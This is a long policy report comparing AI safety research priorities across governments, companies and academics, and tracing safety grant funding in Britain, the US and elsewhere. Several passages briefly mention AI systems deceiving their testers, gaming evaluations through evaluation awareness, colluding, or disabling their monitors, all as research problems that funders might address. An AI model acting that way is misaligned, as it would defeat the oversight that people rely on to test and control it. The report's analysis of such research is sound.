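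A topic is "central" to a group if at least one broad document lists it as a main heading, a top priority or a need in every area the document covers, or if at least a tenth of the safety or ethics papers in a count are about it. It is "named" if it appears less prominently, or only in a paper devoted to that topic. It is "absent" if none of the group's sources treats it as a separate research topic.

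| Topic | Government documents | Companies | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Central (American AI Action Plan) | Central | Central |
| Scalable oversight | Central (Singapore, 2026) | Central, within human feedback | Named |
| Evaluations | Central (most documents) | Central | Central, mostly as red teaming |
| Metrology | Central (the institutes' network) | Absent | Named, as risk modelling |
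| Third-party access | Central (Singapore, 2026) | Named | Named |
| Open-weight safeguards | Central (Singapore, 2026) | Named, as unlearning | Named, as unlearning |
| Incident reporting | Central (Singapore, 2026) | Absent | Named |
| Societal resilience | Central (Singapore, 2026, and Britain) | Named | Named |
| Fairness | Named (Japan) | Named, in two frameworks | Central |

Governments appear more interested in all eight topics partly because there are so many governments, and one document is enough for a topic to be rated "central". No single government gives all eight this much attention. The companies' "absent" rating on incident reporting refers to research on how to collect and compare incident reports, although companies do publish reports of particular incidents.

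### What companies leave to others

Delaney and colleagues looked for topics that companies had published little on and had little reason to take up later. They chose model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and suggested that these might progress slowly without outside money or effort. British public bodies have worked on at least two of them. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was already attempting safety by design when Delaney and colleagues wrote. The later British list of alignment problems includes a multi-agent problem, how to stop AI systems from colluding.

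The prediction about multi-agent safety may not hold for long, though. Companies now sell agents that work with other agents, and customers will complain if their agents corrupt each other's work. Leading developers contributed their safety practices to a 2026 report from Singapore on managing the risks of agents. Academics had been slower to study the topic, and Silva counted only 19 conference papers on multi-agent safety.

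It is harder to interest companies in metrology. A government that oversees competing developers needs their test scores to be comparable, but a developer doesn't need comparable scores to decide whether its own model is safe enough to release.

Third-party access depends on permission as well as research. Strauss and colleagues propose letting approved academics see limited samples of the records that companies keep of their AI systems in use. Accredited auditors would see more, under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because the records might reveal bias or privacy leaks that people could sue over. Banks in the United States already have a similar arrangement. They must report suspicious transactions but aren't liable for reports they make in good faith.

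Such a system would still need technical work, such as finding out how much an auditor can learn from records after a company has removed personal details. Companies could do this research, but they have little reason to hurry.

Developers that keep their models on their own servers can filter requests and close accounts, so they gain little from safeguards for open-weight models that survive retraining by strangers. Neither count of company papers included a Chinese developer, although Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models. The comparison therefore provides little information about the companies with the most reason to study these safeguards.

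### Why the priorities differ

Commercial incentives explain much of the difference in priorities. Training on human feedback, the largest category in the count by Delaney and colleagues, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more useful. A company would be much less pleased by research showing that its chatbot is addictive.

Interpretability fits this explanation less well. It was the companies' second most popular topic, although the 2026 Singapore writers still thought it unclear how much practical advantage the techniques offer. Delaney and colleagues point out that laws requiring explainable decisions could give companies a reason to study it. The companies may also act from conviction, since the founders of all three wanted, among other things, to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Anthropic has also published accounts of people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud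 and malware, even though this is bad publicity.

Unequal access to data is another plausible cause. Governments and academics ask for incident reports because they can't see how people use AI systems, while companies already have the records. But access alone doesn't decide what people study, since companies devote a smaller share of their papers to harms after release than universities do. Access determines who could do this research, and a company with the data may still prefer not to publish what it finds.

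Governments also have legal duties that companies don't, such as national defence, which might explain why weapons are so prominent in American and British documents. However, Silva reports that developers' safety frameworks focus on much the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control.

Fairness is an even clearer counterexample. Britain and the United States both have laws against discrimination, but neither government includes fairness among its current AI safety priorities, so political choices seem to matter more here than legal duties. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover fairness. Nvidia's requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

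Governments do not reliably plan further ahead than companies. By 2023, company researchers had tested ways for weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, in preparation for models that surpass people. The White House asked agencies to emphasise interpretability in September 2025, then left it out of the next budget memorandum ten months later. ARIA cancelled the main part of one research area less than two years after setting it out, although it had a good reason.

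Incentives and access together explain the table best. They account for the topics where companies are weakest, most of which involve showing outsiders what has gone wrong or protecting people from someone else's product. They don't explain why governments disagree with each other about fairness.

### Do the roadmaps neglect present harms?

Silva argues that safety research treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as mere bias, depending on "whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race in the title or abstract, and none named Black communities. Safety measures can also cause racial harm. For example, several studies found that software for detecting toxic language disadvantages speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethics problem.

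Safety papers also use a narrow range of methods. About 94% relied on automated measurements, while only about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from systems in actual use. A researcher who wants to know whether a hospital's software sends too few Black patients to specialists has to examine what happened to the patients, not just benchmark results.

Silva's definitions assigned most research on social bias to ethics, so little of it appeared under safety. Silva acknowledges this and therefore also checked the words researchers used, whichever class their paper was in. Only 3 of 254 papers about race described the harm in safety terms, so the split is not just a result of the definitions. This doesn't necessarily mean that ethics is neglected, since ethics research was still nearly as common as safety research in 2025.

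Another reply is that conference papers are a poor guide to what governments ask for. The 2026 Singapore text has seven policy areas, including child sexual abuse imagery and mental health, where AI is already harming people. It also calls for trials with human participants and describes work on AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized in current research". Britain's institute plans to study whether people are better off after taking AI advice.

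These replies are convincing on present harms in general but not on discrimination, which isn't one of the seven policy areas in the Singapore text. They are only partly convincing on social science. The British list of alignment problems invites economists and cognitive scientists to contribute, but mainly to help make AI systems safer to train. An anthropologist who wanted to study how a welfare office uses a chatbot would have to look elsewhere on the institute's agenda, perhaps under societal resilience, or apply to a different funder.

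### Do they spread attention too widely?

Some people who worry mainly about human extinction make the opposite complaint. In the online forum thread *bpomo's shortform*, bpomo raises the idea of a very exclusive conference to produce something like "Hilbert problems" for AI safety. (David Hilbert was a German mathematician whose 1900 list of unsolved problems influenced his field for decades.) When someone asked whether the Singapore priorities could serve the same purpose, the answer was that most of them had nothing to do with existential risk and that the leading proposals were too broad.

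The person who gave this answer admitted to knowing very little about the Singapore text, so the answer has little value as a review, but the worry behind it is reasonable. A funder who divided $70 million equally among the seven policy areas would spend only $10 million on loss of control and oversight. Good research on image abuse won't help if highly capable systems learn to deceive the people who test them.

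The organisers in Singapore wanted a broad list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes the need for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". Many governments would have found it hard to support a list that ignored child abuse imagery. The 2026 writers also did some prioritising. One of their three critical groups is about AI that resists oversight, so a funder who cares only about that can ignore the rest.

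Some of the broader work would help with highly capable systems anyway. Software that stops a careless agent from deleting a company's database might also stop one trying to disable its monitor, although deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch. Secure ways for outsiders to test a model would be useful for almost every risk.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether someone has solved one of Hilbert's problems, but nobody could say when "better evaluations" had been achieved. Precise problems are possible in parts of AI safety. The British list includes some, about debate and about contracts for workers who might commit sabotage. A funder who wants something like Hilbert's list would do better to start with the British list than with the Singapore text.

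Silva's figures suggest that the two criticisms needn't compete for the same money. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training account for nearly three-quarters of the safety papers at the big conferences, while studies of people and work on control or deception each account for about 1% or less. A government could fund more of both by spending less on the three topics that already attract the most researchers. The main risk is in cutting interpretability, the largest of the three, because it may turn out to be the best way to detect a deceptive model.

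## Grants in the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and the European Union

Britain has published enough about its AI safety grants for them to be compared with the roadmaps. Its best-known fund, the Alignment Project, now totals over £27 million. Even when a grant goes to a topic that a roadmap recommended, the recommendation may not be the reason. Officials may have planned the fund before the roadmap, or written the roadmap to describe research they had already decided to fund.

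### How to tell whether a roadmap moved money

Dates are the easiest evidence to check when assessing whether a roadmap influenced a call for proposals. A roadmap can't have influenced an earlier call unless the funder had seen a draft. It could have influenced a later call, but so could other events in the meantime. Governments and international bodies have also published so many roadmaps that almost any new call follows one of them.

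The wording of a funding call is more direct evidence of a roadmap's influence, since the funder may cite the roadmap or ask for the same research. But officials can add a citation to justify a decision made months before, and they often use documents without citing them. A shared topic is stronger evidence when the topic is unusual. Interpretability is on so many lists that a call for it doesn't show which one, if any, the funder used. A call for ways to tell whether the evidence in an AI debate is independent would probably have come from the British list.

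It also matters whether the money is new. If a ministry renamed a £10 million cybersecurity programme "AI security" and kept funding the same laboratories, the announcement would look like a response to a roadmap, but no extra research would take place. Partners' contributions may not be new either, because a company might give a government fund money it would otherwise have given directly to universities. Detecting either case requires figures for the funder's and partners' total spending on the field before and after the announcement, which press releases rarely include.

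The most informative test of whether a roadmap changed spending compares the topics it recommends with similar topics it doesn't. Suppose a government spends £2 million a year on each of two topics, and a roadmap recommends only one of them. A year later, the government spends £6 million on the recommended topic and £5 million on the other. The other topic's growth suggests that £3 million of the recommended topic's £4 million increase would have come anyway. The remaining £1 million could be due to the roadmap, but even this may be too much, because people who write roadmaps tend to choose topics that are already attracting interest. With sums this small, one large grant could also account for the whole difference.

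Applicants to Britain's Challenge Fund must propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. If applicants are right about this, the fund made their research possible. That doesn't show that the fund itself depended on a roadmap, since officials could have set up the same fund without reading any of the international documents.

### The British programmes

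| Programme | First announced | Announced total | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Early 2024 | £59 million | Several groups of projects |
| Systemic safety grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million, according to a grants directory | 20 projects, up to £200,000 each |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | Up to £200,000 each |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million, later over £27 million | 60 projects, typically £50,000 to £1 million each |

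Adding up the totals would be a mistake. ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, both back the Alignment Project, so any money they gave it could count twice. The programmes also run for different lengths of time, and an announced total can include money not yet awarded.

### Whose money is in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project has the most complete public accounts of the four, though they omit the British government's own contribution. At the launch on 30 July 2025, ministers described a fund of over £15 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), but didn't make clear whether the £15 million included the credits (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

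In February 2026, new and existing partners brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase. It gives the amount as $7.5 million and says that Renaissance Philanthropy, another new partner, is helping to administer it.

| Part of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| All backers at the launch, possibly including up to £5 million in AWS credits | About £15 million |
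| OpenAI, February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft and others, February 2026 | About £6.4 million |
| Total | About £27 million |

The British government provided only part of the fund's £27 million, and its share may be much smaller than the total. Without OpenAI's contribution, public money accounts for at most about £21.4 million, or £16.4 million if the total includes the full £5 million in credits. The public share is probably lower still, because Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders also back the fund. It would also come from several governments, since the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes joined.

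Computing credits also differ from cash. They help a team that wants to train models and can't afford the computing power, but an economist working out a proof can't use them to pay an assistant. The credits may also cost AWS less to provide than their stated value. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that companies that apply can receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

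The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while projects funded by the coalition in general could last 6 to 24 months. A short grant can buy time from people who already work in a field, or pay a mathematician to try a new problem, but it is much less useful for hiring and training new researchers. The institute told applicants that it wouldn't pay for a full four-year PhD. The length of grants may matter as much as the total funding if a roadmap is meant to enlarge a field.

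Official accounts also differ on how much the institute has awarded. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the £27 million as "available" and promised a second round of applications that summer. AISI later wrote on its website that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round and was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Sixty projects sharing £27 million would receive an average of £450,000 each, which is plausible given the usual limit of £1 million. If officials had set some of the money aside for the second round, the first projects received less.

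### What the 60 awards can show

The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (about 7% of all applications), in eight countries.

Five of the projects show how differently a grant can affect what people study:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. One of their topics is what a system should remember and what it should forget, a choice that employers don't have with human workers.
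- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Ordinary optimisers can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The results of the new one should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer training towards safer models.
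- LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing "Scientist AI". One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to act as little like an agent as possible.
- Ben Van Roy of Stanford is working on a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
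- Van Roy, John Duchi and Ramesh Johari are studying what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

The work by Bergemann and Morris fits the economics section of the British agenda, and the Silverstein and Van Roy projects mostly concern learning theory. Scientist AI would fit under several headings. Five projects aren't enough to show how the institute divided its money between the agenda's eleven areas, especially since the institute chose three of the projects to illustrate the range and a Stanford department publicised the other two.

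The economists' project is the most likely to be research that the fund redirected, because it applies established methods from another field to alignment. The new optimiser is less likely to be, because Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the method and the grant pays for larger tests of it. LawZero exists to make AI safer, so it would presumably have worked on Scientist AI anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

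The LawZero grant also shows how closely roadmaps and grants are linked by the people involved in both. Besides his roles in the safety report and the Singapore meetings, Bengio is an expert adviser to the Alignment Project, and UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio had a say in his own organisation's application. But if the grant matches a priority in the safety report, the simplest explanation is that Bengio holds the same views in all of these roles.

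A researcher could get much better evidence about the fund's effect by checking in 2028 whether the 41 shortlisted teams that didn't receive money worked on alignment anyway. If most of them did, the grants probably changed less than the institute hopes. If they went back to other subjects while the 60 winners kept working on alignment, the money made a difference. The winners presumably had stronger proposals, so the fairest comparison would be between teams that only just won and teams that only just lost. Funding all 41 at the average of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million.

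### When the agenda and the budget are one decision

The Alignment Project would easily pass two of the tests. It opened three months after the first Singapore meeting and two months after the British institute published its general research agenda. Its topics also match a roadmap almost perfectly, because the institute wrote its list of alignment problems for this fund. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* introduces those problems as the areas the institute is "excited to fund".

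UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to choose the area of the list that their proposal mostly addressed. Reviewers assessed whether each proposal was relevant to the fund's aims, and the institute particularly welcomed work on the listed priorities. A proposal outside the list could still succeed, but if 55 of the 60 projects matched the list, this would only show that the reviewers had followed their instructions.

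The list therefore describes the spending but did not cause it. The institute's alignment team chose the problems it wanted others to solve, and the institute raised money to pay for solutions.

A list like this can still change what researchers do, even though it didn't enlarge the fund. For example, economists may have applied because they read the economics section. Many applications from people with no earlier papers on AI would be evidence of this, and counting them would be more useful than counting the awards that match the agenda.

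The Singapore Consensus is an unlikely source for the fund. Its 2025 draft drew on work by the British institute, so some of the similarity probably comes from the institute's influence on the Consensus. The institute also had an alignment team looking for research problems before the Singapore meeting. The meeting may have encouraged some partners to contribute, but there is no public evidence that it did.

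It is also hard to tell how much money the fund added to the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The fund's original £15 million, worth about $20 million, was large by comparison, but the fund supports projects lasting up to two years, while Open Philanthropy's figure is for a single year. If philanthropists gave money to the Alignment Project instead of making their own grants, the increase was also smaller than it looks.

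### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund is smaller, at £5 million, according to the UK government. It opened on 5 March 2025 to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The institute wanted research on attacks on AI systems, on misuse and on protecting important services such as hospitals and power grids.

The Singapore Consensus can't have inspired this fund, which opened seven weeks before the 2025 meeting. A later notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, could be misleading on its own because it appeared on 3 July, with a closing date of 1 August. Both the Singapore text and the British agenda were public by then, but the fund was already four months old. Any comparison of dates should therefore use the date of the original decision, which may be earlier than the date on a call.

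The Challenge Fund's priorities more likely came from UK AISI itself than from the International AI Safety Report. In *AISI Challenge Fund*, the institute asks for proposals that address its priority research areas. The report's first full edition came out in late January 2025, so it could have influenced the fund, but five weeks would be a short time to read a long report, agree on a budget and design a grant programme. As in the Alignment Project, one body chooses both the topics and the winners.

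The grants page doesn't list the funded projects, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the money went to the topics in the call. The institute could fix this by publishing their titles and grant amounts, as many public funders do.

### The systemic safety grants, sorted by topic

UK AISI published all the winners of its first grant programme, which funded work on systemic safety. Systemic safety concerns what happens when organisations across society adopt AI, rather than dangerous behaviour by a single model. *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects, chosen from over 300 applications. Each received at most £200,000, so together they cost at most £4 million. Granted AI, an online directory of grants, also lists £4 million for the programme's first phase, and £8.5 million for the whole programme.

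Most of the projects would fit under societal resilience in the institute's later agenda, so the table below divides them more finely. The counts are based on the projects' titles and the institute's short descriptions, and a few projects could go in more than one row.

| Topic | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI in particular industries and services | 5 | Oversight of language models in medicine |
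| Security of AI agents, models and networks | 3 | Testing and certifying agents that operate a computer |
| Work, skills and public services | 3 | Helping workers deal with AI risks in the workplace |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information that could cause disorder after a security incident |
| Privacy | 2 | AI that works out where someone took a photograph |
| Interaction between AI agents | 2 | How agents behave in competitive and cooperative games |
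| Learning from incidents | 1 | How to investigate failures that affect whole systems |
| How AI systems make decisions | 1 | Choices between options when neither is clearly better |
| Accountability in general | 1 | Building resilience and accountability in the use of AI |

Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won a grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI failures. Incident reporting is also a central topic of the 2026 Singapore text, but this overlap is not evidence that the Singapore process influenced the grant, because the institute had announced the programme in May 2024, almost a year before the first Singapore meeting.

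The interim International AI Safety Report, also published in May 2024, warned that AI's effects on society are difficult to assess, which is close to the programme's subject. The same concern probably led to both, since the institute could hardly have designed the programme in response to the report within a few days. However, officials may have known about the draft before publication, because Britain supplied the report's secretariat.

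These grants also cover subjects that were less prominent in the institute's later work. Two of the 20 projects concern privacy, which isn't one of the six areas of risk in the May 2025 agenda, and three others concern workers and public services. Comparing agendas alone would therefore understate the range of research the institute has funded.

The selection was more independent of the institute than it usually is when a single agency runs a programme. Two parts of UKRI managed the assessment, and more than 150 outside reviewers helped produce a shortlist of 82. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist, but the institute made the final choice.

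### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme is larger than any of the institute's funds and older than the main international roadmaps. David Dalrymple had set out its original thesis by early 2024, before even the interim safety report was published. The programme followed the Bletchley summit, but the declaration agreed there contained little about which research to fund and did not mention mathematical guarantees.

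ARIA also combines the agenda and the budget more completely than the institute does. A programme director proposes an idea, and ARIA funds the director to pursue it. In November 2025, ARIA moved £18 million from one research area to software tools because of the rapid progress of commercial AI rather than a new roadmap. The government didn't have to revise a national plan to allow the change.

The £18 million was already in the programme, so it wasn't additional money for AI safety, although the tools received more than they would have without the change. Counting the announcement as new spending would be the same mistake as counting a renamed cybersecurity programme as new spending.

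### Do the calls cite the international documents?

The institute doesn't mention the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report in its guidance to Alignment Project applicants, its announcement of the 20 systemic safety awards, or its grants page, which covers the Challenge Fund and the systemic safety grants. These are the main British documents, and a call for proposals in another country may still cite one of the two.

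The closest thing to a citation is in the press release that launched the Alignment Project. The government mentioned the 2025 safety report as evidence that advanced models were improving quickly and had reached PhD-level knowledge in some areas. It used the report to explain why alignment was urgent, but didn't mention any of its evidence gaps. A scientific assessment could help increase a budget in this way without affecting how officials divide it.

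In the same press release, the government wrote of a "growing global consensus" that alignment is one of the most urgent technical challenges. It was describing the range of organisations that had joined the fund. The phrase could be taken for a reference to the Singapore Consensus, since the Singapore meeting was held about three months earlier, but the government named no document.

On its page of priority research areas, the AI Security Institute suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists of research problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies AI control. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are companies, and Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the fund's advisers. A detailed list of technical problems was probably more useful to applicants than a document that more than 100 people had to find acceptable.

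### Canada, Singapore and the European Union

The Canadian government announced C$50 million for a national AI safety institute in April 2024, a month before the interim safety report and a year before the Singapore meeting. The report and the document from the meeting came too late to affect the original budget, but they could still have influenced how the institute spent it, since governments often approve a sum before choosing projects.

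Canada's clearest commitment to one of the roadmap topics is its support for the British Alignment Project. The Canadian institute and CIFAR, which runs much of the institute's outside research, were among the original backers. The British announcements don't give the size of the Canadian contribution. If it came out of the C$50 million, it redirected money towards alignment but didn't increase Canada's total spending on AI safety.

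In 2022 Singapore set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University with S$50 million for research on technologies such as privacy protection. The centre became the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. The government had committed the money before ChatGPT came out, so the full S$50 million should not be counted as a response to concerns about advanced AI. The new role may have changed what the centre's researchers worked on, but that would be a different effect from new funding.

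Even if Singapore announced a new grant for one of the Consensus topics, such as testing AI agents, it would be hard to tell whether the Consensus had prompted it. The Singapore government hosted the meetings, and one of its agencies has had a representative on the organising committee since 2026, so the government could instead be carrying out plans its officials had brought to the meetings.

In the European Union, law is more likely than any international roadmap to influence research spending. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, was funding work on trustworthy AI before the Bletchley summit. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing general-purpose models for risks that included weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

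Those subjects match the safety report and the Singapore Consensus well, but the EU's own code of practice even better. The AI Office would have needed tests to enforce the EU's rules even without the Singapore Consensus. The contracts are also purchases of a service rather than research grants. A contractor might develop a better test for loss of control, but the AI Office is paying mainly for help checking particular companies' models.

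## Research money in the United States and China

Britain's AI Security Institute chooses research topics and awards grants itself. In the United States, a research priority must pass through the White House budget office, Congress and a funding agency before any laboratory receives money, and it can be lost at each stage.

### From a memorandum to a grant

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but its budget process started more than a year earlier. In September 2025 the White House sent agencies the memorandum that asked them to emphasise interpretability and related topics. The memorandum could influence only what agencies asked for, because Congress ultimately sets research budgets (McKenzie, 2025, *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*). Agencies send their proposals to the budget office, which turns them into the President's request. Congress then appropriates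 money, and agencies publish funding calls and choose among the applicants.

An agency may drop a priority early because it prefers to spend on something else, or the priority may remain in official plans while the White House tries to cut the agency that would fund it. In April 2026 the President asked Congress for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, which had received $8.75 billion the year before. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), NSF expected such a budget to reduce the share of proposals it funds from 18% to 7%. Under that budget, a team encouraged to apply by the September memorandum would have been much less likely to receive funding.

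Congress can refuse such a cut. According to a headline published alongside McKenzie's article, Senate appropriators, unlike the House, proposed a modest increase for NSF ahead of a funding deadline on 11 December. But Congress funds most of NSF's research through one large account that covers many sciences, so NSF could regain its full budget and spend none of the restored money on interpretability.

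Congress can also authorise spending without funding it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027, nearly five times the President's request, but NSF can spend only what Congress provides in a separate appropriation.

The agency makes the final funding decisions. Its staff decide what a call for proposals covers, reviewers judge the submissions, and an August 2025 executive order requires senior political appointees to review discretionary awards.

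### What the federal totals include

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress, gives the closest figure to an official total for US federal spending on AI research. The figure combines spending on programmes mainly about AI with the AI part of other computing research.

| Federal AI research, in billions of dollars | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
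|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes mainly about AI | 2.24 | 2.36 | 1.83 |
| AI work in other computing programmes | 1.67 | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| Total | 3.91 | 4.19 | 2.82 |

The real fall in 2026 is probably smaller than the apparent one of a third, because the figures for that year are what the President requested in May 2025, not what Congress provided. The request would have cut NSF's computing research from $1.96 billion to $0.84 billion, but Congress gave NSF as a whole only about 3% less than in 2025. The National Science and Technology Council also notes that agencies tend to spend more than requested in high-priority fields.

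None of these figures is for safety research alone. Agencies report their spending under 12 broad subjects, including AI. The council describes work on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems as part of that subject, but doesn't say how much agencies spend on it. Some relevant projects may be reported under cybersecurity instead, and others under robotics, where safety usually means that a machine doesn't injure people nearby.

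Better bookkeeping would solve only part of the problem, because some research fits more than one category. A study of why a model misreads tumour scans could count as medicine, interpretability or both. The National Institutes of Health accounted for more than half of the AI work in other computing programmes in 2025, so the way such studies are classified could change the total considerably. The only way to estimate safety spending from public records is to look for programmes that are clearly about safety.

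### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

The clearest early example is NSF's call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, published in February 2023. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years in partnership with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It expected to make about nine grants a year, each worth up to $1.5 million and lasting up to four years.

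Applicants had to define safety precisely for their whole system, and then provide evidence of it from experiments or mathematical proof. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate. Without that rule, applicants could have presented almost any machine-learning project as safety research. NSF also excluded work on defending systems against attackers, which later became central to American priorities.

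NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would test AI for power grids under rare conditions, while Princeton researchers would build a monitor that intervenes when a robot or self-driving car is about to do something unsafe. Judging by their descriptions, only two of the 11 projects are clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, aimed for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended.

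This programme predates the roadmaps published since Bletchley, so none of them can have prompted it. It also predates the Biden administration's strategic plan by about three months. The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. The programme ran for the two years originally planned, so its end is not evidence of a cut.

NSF's later spending on the AI Action Plan went mostly to areas other than safety research. In a newsletter about work that supports the plan, NSF's computing directorate listed $100 million for AI research institutes and $75 million for open AI models for science. It also mentioned planning grants for places to test AI in uses such as disaster response. This testing might produce useful evaluations, but the newsletter lists no funding call specifically for safety research.

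### CAISI's budget

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, is one of the few bodies whose budget the White House wants to increase. According to the House Science Committee, the President requested an extra $16 million for fiscal year 2027, which would bring CAISI's total to $27 million. That implies a budget of about $11 million in 2026.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating the abilities and weaknesses of American and foreign models and the threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of the most capable models, and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also pay for 34 new AI positions at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST's research on quantum technology and biotechnology would shrink.

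This is the best evidence that the administration will seek money for at least one kind of safety research, testing for dangerous capabilities. But it is still a request, and some of the money would go toward CAISI's other job, helping American AI compete abroad.

### AI Forge and other defence programmes

The American programme with the clearest link to a roadmap is AI Forge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs with NSF and CAISI. DARPA's applicant guide, *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the sentence in the AI Action Plan that recommended such a programme. The programme's original three topics are the same as the plan's: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Officials chose the detailed problems with help from a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

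Some of these problems go well beyond making military software reliable, so the programme's defence grants wouldn't pay only for finding ordinary mistakes. One problem is to build secure *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, assuming the agent may be pursuing goals its operators didn't intend. Another is to design tests that agents can't game through evaluation awareness, so a team could get defence money to study that problem directly.

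DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, according to its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). The programme's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs. Each university could submit only one proposal per round, and only American citizens and permanent residents could lead a project. Teams should generally release their results under open-source licences so that companies and other universities can use successful methods.

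*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a government press release republished by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, puts AI Forge at $40 million but does not give the period this covers. The money would pay for 26 projects if each cost $1.5 million and administration cost nothing. AI Forge would be about the same size as Britain's Alignment Project, which has £27 million.

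In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Officials have since published problems for a second round, which add a fourth topic, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. This topic covers checking scientific results that are beyond human expertise, a form of scalable oversight. The same page gives CAISI a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials kept developing AI Forge, which was already under way, even though the July 2026 budget memorandum left out its topics.

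Two other defence efforts are partly relevant. DARPA's CLARA combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can verify a system's conclusions (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). It resembles ARIA's Safeguarded AI, though DARPA's examples include medical decisions and supply chains rather than containing a powerful agent. The Defense Department is also paying $7.5 million over five years for a university project on a similar combination. The project could make autonomous systems more dependable, according to Ventsias (2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*).

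| Programme | Announced | Amount | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | $20 million planned | $10.9 million awarded to 11 projects; call archived |
| CLARA | February 2026 | Not given in the announcement | Proposals were due in April 2026 |
| CAISI's 2027 budget | April 2026 | $27 million requested | Awaiting Congress |
| AI Forge | June 2026 | $40 million | Second round in preparation |
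| University project on learning and logic | October 2026 | $7.5 million over five years | Funded |

The Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up other sciences, is much larger. The Energy Department announced 278 first-phase awards in July 2026, and UW–Madison (2026) reports that its five awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 each. If those are typical, all 278 total between $139 million and $209 million for nine months' work.

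### The audit of the Action Plan

The Wilson Center counts 103 recommendations in the AI Action Plan. As of 27 August 2026, the government had completed 7, partly implemented 54, and was still working on 9. The auditors could not verify the status of the other 33 from public records.

In these figures, "completed" means that the government has produced a public administrative output, and most of the evidence is things like guidance, task forces and calls for proposals. A recommendation to start a research programme could therefore count as partly implemented before any researcher had been paid. The 33 unverifiable recommendations aren't necessarily failures, because some of the work may be secret.

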